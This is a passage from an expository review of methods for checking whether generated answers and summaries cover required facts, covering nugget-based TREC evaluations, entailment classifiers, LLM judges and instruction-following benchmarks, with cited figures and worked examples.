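Marton and Radul (2006), in *Nuggeteer*, measured agreement with assessors on both system rankings and single nuggets. Their program also relies on shared words but gives a yes or no for each nugget, as an assessor does. Its rankings for 2003 to 2005 had a τ of 0.86 to 0.90 with the official ones. The F1 for its decisions on single nuggets was only 0.66 in 2003 and 0.70 in 2004, but 0.86 in 2005. Marton and Radul consider these F1 figures somewhat too low, because an assessor credits the best of several passages that contain a nugget, while the program credits the first. They also warn that the 2005 figure may be too high, because the runs were anonymised and they could not prevent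 runs from the same institution from appearing in both the training and test data.

### How AutoNuggetizer works

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, gave both the listing and the reading to a language model. They tested their program, AutoNuggetizer, at TREC 2024 on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. The 301 questions came from the logs of the Bing search engine, and answers could have up to 400 words. The program works in five steps:

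1. An LLM-based tool called UMBRELA picks out the passages that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o goes through these passages and repeatedly updates a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, with the most important first.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o receives the question, an answer and up to ten nuggets at a time, and labels each nugget "support", "partial support" or "not support".
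5. The program divides the number of vital nuggets labelled "support" by the total number of vital nuggets. A run's score is the average over all questions.

A second score does the same for all nuggets, vital and okay. Neither score gives credit for partial support. A wordy answer loses no points, since the scores measure only recall.

For comparison, NIST's assessors edited nugget lists that GPT-4o had drafted for 36 of the questions, spending about an hour on each. They wrote the lists for another 20 questions themselves, spending about two and a half hours on each. The assessor responsible for a list then checked each answer for the nuggets on that list, without seeing the model's labels.

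### The triangle trade

Pradeep and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". According to the sample answer, the rulers captured people inland, took them to the coast and supplied them to European traders in exchange for economic benefits, and their involvement was crucial to the success and expansion of the slave trade.

The table compares GPT-4o's labels for five sample nuggets with a POURPRE-style word count. For each nugget, the count uses the answer sentence that shares the most words with it and ignores possessive endings. Pradeep and colleagues print only the beginning and end of the answer, so the counts for the whole answer could be higher.

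| Nugget | Importance | Words shared | GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | 5 of 8 (0.63) | Support |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | 4 of 8 (0.50) | Not support |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | 3 of 6 (0.50) | Partial support |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | 6 of 9 (0.67) | Support |
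| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | 4 of 8 (0.50) | Partial support |

The two supported nuggets have the highest overlap, but not by much. Half of the words in the nugget about wars match, but these are "African", "rulers", "to" and "slaves", which could appear in almost any sentence on the subject. Matching word stems, so that "capture" matches "capturing", raises the first nugget to 7 of 8 but also raises the nugget about wars to 5 of 8.

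The score from GPT-4o's labels depends heavily on the value of partial support:

| Nuggets counted | Partial support = 0 | Partial support = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| The four vital ones | 2 / 4 = 0.50 | 2.5 / 4 = 0.625 |
| All five | 2 / 5 = 0.40 | 3 / 5 = 0.60 |

The partial label for the nugget about firearms is more convincing than the one for the nugget about slavery within Africa. The answer mentions an exchange but not firearms, so there is some reason to call the first nugget partly covered. The printed text doesn't cover slavery within Africa, so unless the missing part does, GPT-4o gave partial support for a mention of the general topic.

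The list of nuggets matters at least as much as the labels. In a sample of five from the assessor's edited list for the same question, the only vital nugget is that African rulers sold slaves to European traders, and the assessor found it in the answer. The other four, such as the sale of criminals and debtors, are "okay" nuggets that the assessor did not find. On that sample, the answer scores 1.0 for vital nuggets and 0.2 for all five. (Both samples come from longer lists, so none of these figures is the answer's real score.)

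GPT-4o also wrote the sample answer, so one model produced the answer, the list of required facts and the verdict. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that such circularity makes an evaluation invalid, because a judge may reward answers for sounding like its own. Dietz offers a prototype tool in which people decide which facts matter, and a model only rewords those facts and looks for them in the answers. The tool also shows which answers a nugget would match, so that people can spot nuggets worded so narrowly that they match nothing or so broadly that they match every good answer. Dietz reports no test of whether the tool produces better verdicts.

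### Agreement per system and per answer

Research groups submitted 146 runs. AutoNuggetizer can score all of them on all 301 questions, but the assessors had time to score only 45 runs on 56 questions.

On the questions where assessors edited GPT-4o's drafts, the two rankings of systems had a τ of 0.887 for vital nuggets, so about 94% of pairs were in the same order. Where assessors wrote the lists themselves, τ was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Part of the difference comes from the smaller number of questions, since τ was 0.826 on 20 of the edited questions. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the drafts may also have anchored the assessors, in which case 0.887 somewhat overstates the agreement.

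Agreement was much lower on single questions. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the answers to each question separately, the average τ on the edited questions was 0.490. Ignoring ties, the program and the assessors disagreed about which of two answers was better roughly one time in four. When GPT-4o only checked answers against the assessors' edited lists, τ rose to 0.662, or about one disagreement in six. About a third of the disagreement therefore came from the lists of facts. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their framework is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

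Even the agreement on systems may be less impressive than it looks, because it is easy to tell good systems from bad ones. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Li of *XIFBench*) cites a study by Clarke and Dietz in which τ between manual and automatic assessments fell from 0.89 across 75 systems to 0.51 among the top 20. Li and colleagues checked their own method for generating nuggets for the same problem and found almost no drop on a subset of runs.

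### Was the model stricter than the assessors?

Pradeep and colleagues report that GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors. Whether it was stricter depends on how one counts partial support, as the shares of each label on the same nuggets and answers show.

| Nuggets | Who labelled | Support | Partial support | Not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by assessors | Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
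| Edited by assessors | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Written by assessors | Assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| Written by assessors | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o judged nuggets fully supported less often than the assessors did, but it rejected them less often too. If partial support earns no credit, the average score on the edited nuggets is 35.6% from the assessors and 27.2% from GPT-4o. With half credit, the gap almost disappears (38.9% against 36.6%), and with full credit, GPT-4o's average is higher. The averages are equal when partial support earns about 0.7 of full credit on the edited lists and 0.64 on the others.

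Under the official scoring, most of GPT-4o's errors were false fails. If the assessors' judgments are treated as correct, GPT-4o withheld full support from about a third of the edited nuggets that the assessors had fully credited, and gave full support to about 5% of those they had not. The results for the lists written from scratch are similar, so whether GPT-4o had drafted the nuggets made little difference to this comparison. Agreement beyond chance (κ) on whether a nugget had full support works out at about 0.65 for both sets.

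The middle label, partial support, was the main source of disagreement. GPT-4o used it almost three times as often as the assessors on the edited nuggets, so the assessors must have chosen a different label in at least 65% of those cases, and in at least 80% on the lists written from scratch. GPT-4o wasn't necessarily wrong, because only one assessor labelled each question and nobody knows how often two people would have agreed on partial support. Pradeep and colleagues also caution that another model or prompt might behave differently.

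### What partial coverage is worth

Part of the problem is that GPT-4o's prompt defines partial support only as a nugget being "partially captured". Other schemes define partial support differently or give it a different value.

| Scheme | What earns a middle grade | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| POURPRE | Some of the nugget's words occur in one passage | The share of words |
| AutoNuggetizer | The answer "partially" captures the nugget | None |
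| *Clarify-Then-Search* | The core statement is there but a critical qualifier is missing | Half |
| Dietz | Grades between 1 (a reference to the topic only) and 5 (perfect coverage) | Rises with the grade |

*Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable definition of half credit. If the nugget is "The F16 first flew in 1974" and an answer says only that it first flew in the 1970s, the answer gets half credit because it contains the core statement but not the exact year. Judges could still disagree about the nugget about firearms. A judge could treat the exchange as the core and the firearms as a qualifier, or decide that the firearms were essential.

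The weight given to partial coverage can also reverse a ranking. If there are four vital nuggets, one answer might fully cover two and omit the rest, while another fully covers one and partly covers the other three. The first answer scores higher when partial coverage earns no credit (0.50 to 0.25), but the second scores higher when it earns half credit (0.625 to 0.50). If partial coverage is worth *w*, the order changes at *w* = 1/3, where 2 = 1 + 3*w*. A developer who gives half credit may therefore end up with answers that mention every nugget but explain few of them fully.

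It is unclear how often this happens with real systems. Pradeep and colleagues report rankings only with partial support worth nothing, and Huang and colleagues fixed its value at one half. Huang and colleagues did vary the judge, however. They tested whether search results improve when a model first asks the user a clarifying question, and scored the results on 518 queries by the nuggets they covered. With the model ERNIE as judge, a question from GPT-5.2 raised the average score from 19.4 to 26.5 out of 100. The score rose from 27.7 to 29.8 with a GPT judge, and from 32.2 to 34.6 with a Claude judge. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the order of the three setups they compared stayed the same. But the measured benefit was about two thirds smaller with the GPT and Claude judges than with ERNIE, a large difference for anyone deciding whether clarifying questions are worth asking.

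Averaging over nuggets can also hide the loss of the most important fact. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o remove the most important information from answers to 6,733 queries, then scored both versions with AutoNuggetizer. For example, one altered answer about Geronimo no longer said that he was an Apache. On questions with a single right answer, recall of all nuggets fell by only 8.6 points, from 27.7% to 19.1%, while recall of vital nuggets fell by 25 points, from 52.4% to 27.5%. The altered answers were also shorter and lacked some minor facts, so the missing key fact does not explain the whole drop.

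Wanner and colleagues tested a pass-or-fail rule that flagged every answer missing at least one vital nugget, and it did a poor job of separating altered answers from originals. On these questions, it flagged 68% of the altered answers and 54% of the originals. On open-ended questions, which had about ten vital nuggets each, it flagged 91% of the altered answers and 87% of the originals. Such a rule depends on the quality of the list, and the vital nuggets on these lists evidently included many facts that a normal answer leaves out.

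### Facts that also need a citation

In RAGTIME, a TREC 2025 task, a report could state a fact in full and receive no credit for it. Systems wrote reports in English from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, and had to cite the articles (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). One request was for theories about how Machu Picchu was built. For the main task, assessors wrote an average of 16 nuggets per request, each with a question and its acceptable answers. In a trial run, language models had produced the nuggets from passages that assessors highlighted, and the average was 146 per request.

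The assessors read 24,399 report sentences and found at least one nugget in 9,485 of them. But a nugget counts as covered only if the citations also support the sentence. Every cited article must fully support the sentence on its own. Partial support counts as none, because the label does not show which part of the sentence lacks support.

This is a sensible protection against invented facts, but it is stricter than a requirement to cover certain content. Suppose a report says that the builders of Machu Picchu shaped the stones with hammerstones and moved them up ramps, and cites one article for the tools and another for the ramps. Each fact has a source, but neither article supports the whole sentence, so the report gets no credit for either fact. The writer could avoid this by splitting the sentence in two.

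The rule also means that a wrong judgment about a citation can make the coverage score wrong. The track needed 25,032 judgments on whether an article supported a sentence, but a mistake in assigning the work left 7,961 undone, so GPT-5 Mini made them instead. On 1,000 pairs that people had also judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. Lawrie and colleagues say this is similar to their own agreement with the assessors on a small sample. If the model recognises 81% of the articles that support a sentence, and its errors are independent, a correct sentence with two good citations passes about 66% of the time.

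Writing nuggets as questions changes how partial coverage works, because a question can have several answers. In RAGTIME, a report got full credit for giving any one of them. In DoGMaTiQ, a language model classifies each question by whether one answer is enough or the report must give them all. One answer is enough for the height of the Statue of Liberty, where "305 feet" and "93 meters" are both right. But for "What caused the First World War?", the one-answer rule would give full credit to an essay with a single cause, while the all-answers rule would require every cause on the list. Neither rule can set a requirement in between, such as any three causes.

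## Facts and viewpoints missing from a text compared with its sources

The TREC assessors worked from a list of facts for each question. Often a checker has no such list, only the documents that the text draws on. A summary of a court opinion, or a chatbot's answer based on two web pages, should include whatever in those documents matters to the reader. The checker then has to work out what the text should contain as well as whether it does. The text may also omit a viewpoint. If two sources disagree and the text reports only one, the account is one-sided even if every sentence is faithful to a source.

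Keyword matching is a poor fit, because a good summary restates its sources in other words. Researchers have mostly turned to entailment.

### What entailment was for

In 2005, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini set the first of a series of public challenges on entailment, described in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*. It was meant to deal with paraphrase, or "the variability of semantic expression". According to *Benchmarking Applied Semantic Inference*, a later account of the challenges, researchers in question answering, information extraction and summarisation had each been building their own solutions to this problem. Entailment was supposed to give them a common one.

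### The text has to entail the fact

A source can entail a summary without the summary entailing the source. If a source says that the council approved $4 million for bridge repairs, and a summary says that it approved money for bridge repairs, the source entails the summary, so the summary is accurate. But the summary does not entail the source, because it omits the amount.

To check a summary's accuracy, an evaluator uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. To check its coverage, the evaluator has to use the summary as the premise and the required fact as the hypothesis. An evaluator who uses the accuracy test to check coverage will pass vague summaries, because a detailed source entails almost any vague version of itself.

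Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) test entailment in both directions in ALCE, the benchmark from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They measure coverage by testing whether an answer entails each claim it should contain, and they check citations by testing whether the cited passages entail each sentence of the answer.

### Shared words as a shortcut

A classifier can answer many entailment questions correctly without using the meaning of the sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

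The training data encouraged this rule. In MNLI, which McCoy and colleagues used for training, 2,158 examples support it and 261 contradict it. To test whether classifiers relied on the rule, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Half of the pairs break the rule or a narrower version of it. Four classifiers that had done well on MNLI's own test set mostly scored below 10% on those pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

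Word overlap remains a problem in tests of whether one text entails another. In the tests for *UNMASK*, an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs with misleading word overlap. Training that targeted the shortcuts UNMASK had found raised the HANS score to 54.3%, which is little better than guessing, and the result varied widely between training runs. BERT is an old model, but the shortcut still works on new datasets. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, entailed pairs share more words than other pairs even after filtering to reduce the difference. A rule that used only the amount of overlap had an F1 of 57% before filtering and 54% on the normal version afterwards. It fell to 40% only on a harder subset.

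The shortcut of relying on shared words causes false passes in a coverage check, especially when the text is long. The premise is the whole text, so the longer it is, the more likely it is to contain all the words of a required fact somewhere. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025), a study of summaries of court opinions and scientific articles, quotes a ruling that attributed the fault for a road accident "10% to the defendant and 90% to the plaintiff". A summary that swapped the two figures would still contain every word of the ruling. A classifier that relied on shared words would count the ruling as covered, just as a keyword check would, but with more computation.

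### Entailment classifiers on real answers

ALCE (2023) checks some answers by string matching and others by entailment. One of its datasets has ambiguous factual questions, such as when the US broke away from England, which could mean the declaration of independence in 1776 or the peace treaty in 1783. For these, a program normalises the reply and each short answer, then checks whether the answer occurs in the reply as an exact substring. Another dataset has "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum, and matching a short string can't show whether a reply has answered them. A language model therefore writes three claims from a human answer, and an NLI classifier with 11 billion parameters tests whether the reply entails each one. The share of claims that the reply entails is called claim recall.

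Gao and colleagues compared claim recall with ROUGE-L, an older measure based on the words that appear in the same order in both a reply and a human answer.

| Reply | ROUGE-L | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| The top search result, copied | 19.1 | 3.0 |

Copying the top search result scores nearly as well as ChatGPT's answer on ROUGE-L, but it scores the worst of the three on claim recall. That counts in favour of entailment, but the classifier's individual verdicts were less impressive. They matched Gao and colleagues' hand labels on 80.0% of 120 pairs of replies and claims. By the classifier's count, ChatGPT's replies covered only 12% of the claims. If the labelled sample was similar, marking every claim "not covered" might have matched the hand labels more often.

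*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends this kind of evaluation to answers based on multimedia sources. It reuses ALCE's entailment-based claim recall but leaves out its exact matching as unsuitable for long texts.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between an NLI classifier and a large language model. Four programs had extracted short claims from chatbot answers, and the researchers tested whether each claim followed from its source sentence, which measures accuracy rather than coverage. They labelled 80 claims themselves and counted the conflicts.

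| Checker | Premise | Conflicts with the researchers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | The sentence | 32 |
| NLI classifier | The sentence, its context and the question | 12 |
| GPT-4o | The sentence, its context and the question | 5 |

Given only the sentence, the classifier rejected claims that depended on context. One sentence read "However, it was not implemented until 1998", and the previous sentence identified "it" as the programming language Plankalkül. Adding the context fixed many such cases, but the input often exceeded the classifier's limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers had to cut some of it. The classifier also performed poorly on claims that combined information from several places. All of these problems would arise in a coverage check, where the premise is a whole text.

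The 80 claims provide much less evidence about false passes. By GPT-4o's labels on the full collection, between 89% and 99% of each program's claims were entailed, so probably only about four of the 80 were not. A program that accepted every claim would have done about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrongly accepted three claims, so it may have missed most of the few it should have rejected. One of the three named NASA as the owner of the Curiosity rover, which is true but was not in the text.

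### Do classifiers beat word counts?

Two other tests are closer to coverage, and in both of them the classifiers did little better than counting shared words.

Elaraby and Litman compared several automatic measures with two legal experts' ratings of how well 87 summaries covered the main arguments of court opinions. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order, agreed with the experts' ranking at a Kendall's τ of 0.391. The best of four versions of SummaC, which relies on an entailment classifier, reached 0.387. Elaraby and Litman's own method, which uses GPT-4o to judge one fact at a time, reached 0.465. With only 87 summaries, these differences are too small to rank the measures reliably, but there is no sign that the classifier helped.

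In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contains a particular fact, and the other leaves it out but keeps the rest. They measured each checker by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher omission score to a random summary without its fact than to a random summary with it. Guessing would score 0.5. Exact matching scored 0.512, the share of the fact's words found in the summary scored 0.609, and the best NLI classifier scored 0.640.

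Karkehabadi and colleagues' own method avoids looking for the fact in the summary. They alter the fact in the source, for instance by changing "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds", and ask how much less probable a language model then finds the unchanged summary. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, *S* is the summary, *X* is the source and *X*′ is the altered source, the effect is

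Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′).

Altering the fact should make a summary that mentions the three quarters much less probable, but should hardly change the probability of one that omits them. With one alteration per fact, the AUROC was between 0.713 and 0.779 on four models. Averaging over several alterations raised it to between 0.764 and 0.825.

But the summaries' probabilities also changed when Karkehabadi and colleagues reworded the source without changing its meaning. After they subtracted that effect from the single-alteration score, the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, about the same as counting words. Much of the method's advantage therefore seems to have come from sensitivity to wording, which entailment was supposed to remove.

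### Three ways to find what is missing

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods for finding information in the sources that a response leaves out. A large language model carries out all three, including the entailment step. Dejl and colleagues chose a general model over a dedicated NLI classifier because they expected it to cope better with complex statements that require background knowledge. The study therefore tests ways of organising the comparison, but not how well NLI classifiers perform.

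The entailment method has five steps:

1. The model splits the response and each source into atomic statements.
2. It rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, replacing "he" with a name, and splits any that still make two claims. "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" becomes two statements.
3. It rates how relevant each source statement is to the user's question on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program drops those below 3.5.
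4. It labels pairs of statements as entailment, contradiction or neutral.
5. The program merges equivalent statements and counts a source statement as covered if a statement in the response entails it, directly or through a chain of other statements.

The score is the share of relevant source statements that the response covers:

coverage = covered / (covered + missing).

Unlike AutoNuggetizer, which keeps at most 20 nuggets, this method sets no limit on the number of facts, and the fourth step becomes expensive. If the response has *R* statements and the sources have *C* relevant ones, the model must make

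2*RC* + *C*(*C* − 1)

comparisons. For 20 response statements and 60 source statements, that is 2 × 20 × 60 + 60 × 59 = 5,940. Only 1,200 of these ask whether a response statement entails a source statement. The others are mainly there to identify duplicates, so that a fact which appears in three sources counts once. With 120 source statements, the total would be 19,080.

The question-answering method uses questions instead of statements. The model writes questions about the content of the response and the sources, removes duplicate and irrelevant ones, and answers the rest separately from each text. It compares only answers to the same question, which avoids most of the comparisons. It can also read a whole text before answering, whereas the entailment method compares two isolated sentences.

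The direct method is a single prompt. The model receives the question, the sources and the response, and lists the covered and missing facts.

### An answer that takes one side

In one test case, the question is whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. One of two Wikipedia passages states that it does, and the other states that it doesn't and that Microsoft has ended support. The response includes only the claim that it works.

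The direct prompt returned one covered fact and two missing ones, for a score of 1/3. The entailment method also identified the claims in the second passage as missing. The question-answering method found the same omission but also listed Windows 11 as missing, although nobody had asked about it. If its two identical answers about Windows 11 count once, it found one covered item and four missing ones, for a score of 1/5.

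All three methods detected that the response was one-sided. No list of keywords would have revealed this, because the response contains "Office 2013", "works" and "Windows Server 2022".

A fair response can score lower than a one-sided one if the checker applies entailment strictly. For example, "One source says that Office 2013 runs on Windows Server 2022, and another says that it does not" reports both views but entails neither, because it only attributes them to sources. An answer that states one view as fact does entail that view, so it would score higher unless the evaluator told the checker to accept attributed claims.

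### How the three methods did

Dejl and colleagues ran each method with five open models on two datasets. The first has 1,200 responses that people labelled by whether they used both, one or neither of two conflicting Wikipedia passages. A method was counted as correct if it gave full coverage to a response that used both passages, zero to one that used neither, and anything in between to one that used a single passage. This is a loose test, because scores of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally acceptable for a response that uses one passage. The second dataset has 500 cases with conflicting texts generated by a language model.

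They also checked 50 outputs from the best version of each method by hand, without knowing which method produced each one. An output counted as fully correct only if it included every relevant fact, and every fact in it was correct, relevant, not duplicated and in the right list.

| Method | Fully correct outputs | Best average score on the two datasets | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment between statements | 48% | Below the other two with every model | Covered facts listed as missing, or the reverse |
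| Question answering | 66% | 0.81 | Relevant facts absent, duplicates |
| Direct prompt | 88% | 0.85 | The same kinds as the others, but fewer |

Dejl and colleagues attribute the poor result for entailment mainly to comparing statements in isolation. Two sentences may mean the same thing in context but look unrelated without it, as in the Plankalkül case.

The hand check probably exaggerates the differences, because a method that lists more facts has more chances to make a mistake. In the Office case, the entailment method listed six source statements before merging and the direct prompt listed three. If each statement independently had a 95% chance of being right, all three would be right 86% of the time and all six 74%. That difference is too small to explain a gap between 88% and 48%, and entailment also came last in the automatic test. However, the sample of 50 outputs is small, so the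 95% interval for the direct prompt runs from about 76% to 94%.

The direct prompt's average score also varied more across the five models, with a standard deviation of 0.044 against 0.009 for question answering. On the second dataset, question answering did significantly better with three of the five. Dejl and colleagues examined some of those cases for one model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that the direct prompt sometimes failed to match equivalent statements with different wording in the long source texts. So paraphrase can cause a language model to miss matches too. Question answering avoided this problem because the model tended to give the same answer however the text was worded.

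The direct prompt looks like the best checker to start with, provided that users test it with their own model and on texts of the length they need.

### What a coverage score depends on

A coverage score is hard to interpret without knowing the method that produced it. Dejl and colleagues scored gpt-oss-120b's answers to 500 questions and found an average coverage of 0.71 with the question-answering method and 0.83 with the direct prompt. They attributed the difference to the question-answering method picking out more facts.

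There is no natural place to stop splitting a text into claims, as Metropolitansky and Larson point out. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but an evaluator could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists". An answer that mentions only California's ban covers one of the two original claims, or 50%. If the list also includes the claim about at least one state, the same answer covers two of three. A requirement to cover 80% of the source material is therefore not well defined until someone fixes the list of claims.

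A text also scores higher on coverage for repeating whatever its sources contain. Dejl and colleagues' prompt for summarising sources includes a sample passage about a possible ninth planet, with a sentence about cryptographers who believe that crop circles encode its coordinates. The prompt's sample summary keeps that sentence. If the relevance filter also kept it, a sensible answer that left out the crop circles would lose credit. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not account for source reliability and advise users to choose trustworthy sources.

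### Missing or misstated

In Dejl and colleagues' score, a fact counts as missing whether the response ignores it or contradicts it. Elaraby and Litman separate the two cases. They take the sentences annotators marked as important to the argument, have GPT-4o break them into facts, and ask a judge whether each fact is supported by the summary, missing from it or wrong in it. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary supports, and the summary's score is the average over its arguments.

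A keyword check may detect that a summary omits the division of fault in the road accident, but it cannot detect that a summary reverses the figures.

Omissions were far more common than errors. Elaraby and Litman tested eight small open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. On 100 court opinions, with GPT-4o as the judge, 35.5% to 56.3% of the facts were missing from the summaries and 2.0% to 4.6% were wrong. For scientific articles, 33.5% to 49.9% were missing and less than 1% were wrong. Some omissions were inevitable, because the models had a word limit and the prompt did not say what was important. But human-written summaries of the same opinions covered almost all of the facts.

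The line between missing and wrong facts depends on the judge. When a DeepSeek model replaced GPT-4o as judge of the same opinions and summaries, the missing share fell to between 30.5% and 49.1%, and the wrong share rose to between 3.1% and 5.5%. Some of the difference may come from facts that a summary distorts or states incompletely, which a judge could reasonably put in either category.

### When omissions are rare

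Strong models omit very little when working from short sources, so false alarms can outnumber real omissions. Cue-word checks have the same problem when counterarguments are rare.

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on a task where the required facts are known exactly. A system receives up to seven facts from a database, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and must express all of them in a short text. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from the GLM family, then judged whether each fact was in the text. The researchers checked 110 texts from T5-large, an older model trained for the task, and 110 from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent general model given only a prompt and a few examples.

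| System | Texts with an omission | DeepSeek's alarms that were right | GLM's alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 11 of 110 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 13 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 1 of 110 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

DeepSeek's precision fell from 63% to 50% and GLM's rose from 69% to 100%, but they raised only three alarms in total on Nemotron's texts, too few for either change to mean anything. It is more interesting that precision did not collapse. DeepSeek raised a false alarm on 6 of the 99 complete texts from T5-large. At that rate, it would have raised six or seven false alarms on Nemotron's texts, but it raised only one.

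| Share of texts with an omission | False-alarm rate on complete texts | Right alarms per 1,000 texts | False alarms per 1,000 texts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% (DeepSeek on T5-large) | 91 | 55 | 63% |
| 1% | 6% (if the rate had stayed the same) | 9 | 60 | 13% |
| 1% | 1% (DeepSeek on Nemotron) | 9 | 9 | 50% |

This is likely because the false alarms concerned facts that T5-large had garbled or stated without a qualifier. A better system makes fewer such errors, so the judge has fewer of them to misreport as missing facts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's precision on one system holds for another, whether the other system is better or worse.

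The two judges were less reliable on separate questions about whether the texts contained errors or unsupported additions. For T5-large, 11 of DeepSeek's 21 alarms and 11 of GLM's 14 were correct, but for Nemotron, only 1 of DeepSeek's 6 and neither of GLM's 2 were. On the full test set, the judges also agreed much less on the recent models (κ of 0.32 to 0.45) than on the trained ones (0.62 to 0.68). Priyanka and colleagues conclude that where real errors are scarce, each judge raises its own false alarms. Requiring both judges to agree on an alarm should remove many of these, but it would miss errors that only one detects.

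Overlooked omissions are harder to catch than false alarms because nothing is flagged for a person to check, and Metropolitansky and Larson's work suggests that judges tend to overlook omissions. In their study, GPT-4o broke sentences into pieces of information and decided whether a set of extracted claims covered each piece. They reviewed 806 verdicts and disagreed with only 25, but in 24 of those GPT-4o had wrongly called a piece covered. For example, it decided that the claims "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical" together established that music releases dopamine, which they do not. An overall error rate of 3% can therefore hide a much higher rate among the pieces that were missing.

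Priyanka and colleagues' judges found 10 and 9 of the 11 texts in which T5-large had left something out. One researcher had labelled the texts, and a second, who could see the judges' explanations, settled the disputed cases. The figures therefore exclude any omission that both the first researcher and the judges overlooked, so the true detection rate may be lower.

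## Content rules in instruction-following benchmarks

A checker has to read the sources to notice what a summary omits. Checking a chatbot's response to an instruction is easier in one respect, because the user has already written down the requirements. For example, a user might ask for a travel itinerary in a friendly tone, under 500 words, that recommends how long to stay at each destination. Only the recommended stays are a content-coverage requirement. Designers of instruction-following benchmarks have to decide how to check each kind of requirement.

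### Content as a list of keywords

*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,106 generated instructions, each with its own Python check. Its "content" rules require particular keywords, punctuation marks or identifiers. The 18 models tested scored between 80% and 89% on these rules, although the best overall score was 67.5%. The content scores measure how well models insert requested words, not how well they cover required content.

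Other benchmarks put keyword rules and rules about meaning in the same category. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of content rules: an article must contain the keyword "happy"; a response must present a phenomenon, then its cause, then a solution; and an article must not contain any examples or anecdotes. Code can check the first rule, but the other two require a reader.

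### One question for each requirement

InfoBench (2024), an early alternative, splits each instruction into yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers for each response. AdvancedIF (2025) uses criteria written by experts and also covers long conversations and system prompts (standing instructions from an application's developer). Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, count 2,250 questions for InfoBench's 500 instructions, or 4.5 each, and 12,442 criteria for AdvancedIF's 1,645 instructions, or about 7.6 each.

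For the itinerary, one question would be whether the text gives a recommended stay for every destination. A failed question shows the user what is missing, but the score is only as accurate as the judge's answers.

Purpura and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with two people on 250 responses. The judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, while their agreement with each other was 0.94. The judge may also be lenient on some rules. It rated all seven models as following "avoid contradictions" at least 99% of the time, which could mean that the models rarely contradict themselves or that the judge rarely detects contradictions.

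### Code and a language model on the same pairs

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, compared the two kinds of checker directly. They used 444 pairs of responses from the same team's earlier *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o had written eight responses to each instruction, and the team had paired one that met every rule with one that broke at least one. The checker has to choose the better response. In 264 of the pairs, the worse response broke only a single rule. (The dataset is called IFBench, as is the unrelated test by Pyatkin and colleagues.)

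The rules concern length, format, keywords, style and content. Peng and colleagues call the first three "hard" and the other two "soft". They tried checking responses with code that a language model wrote for each rule, and with a language model that judged the responses directly. The judge was either QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, or Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't. They also tried using code for the hard rules and QwQ-32B for the soft ones.

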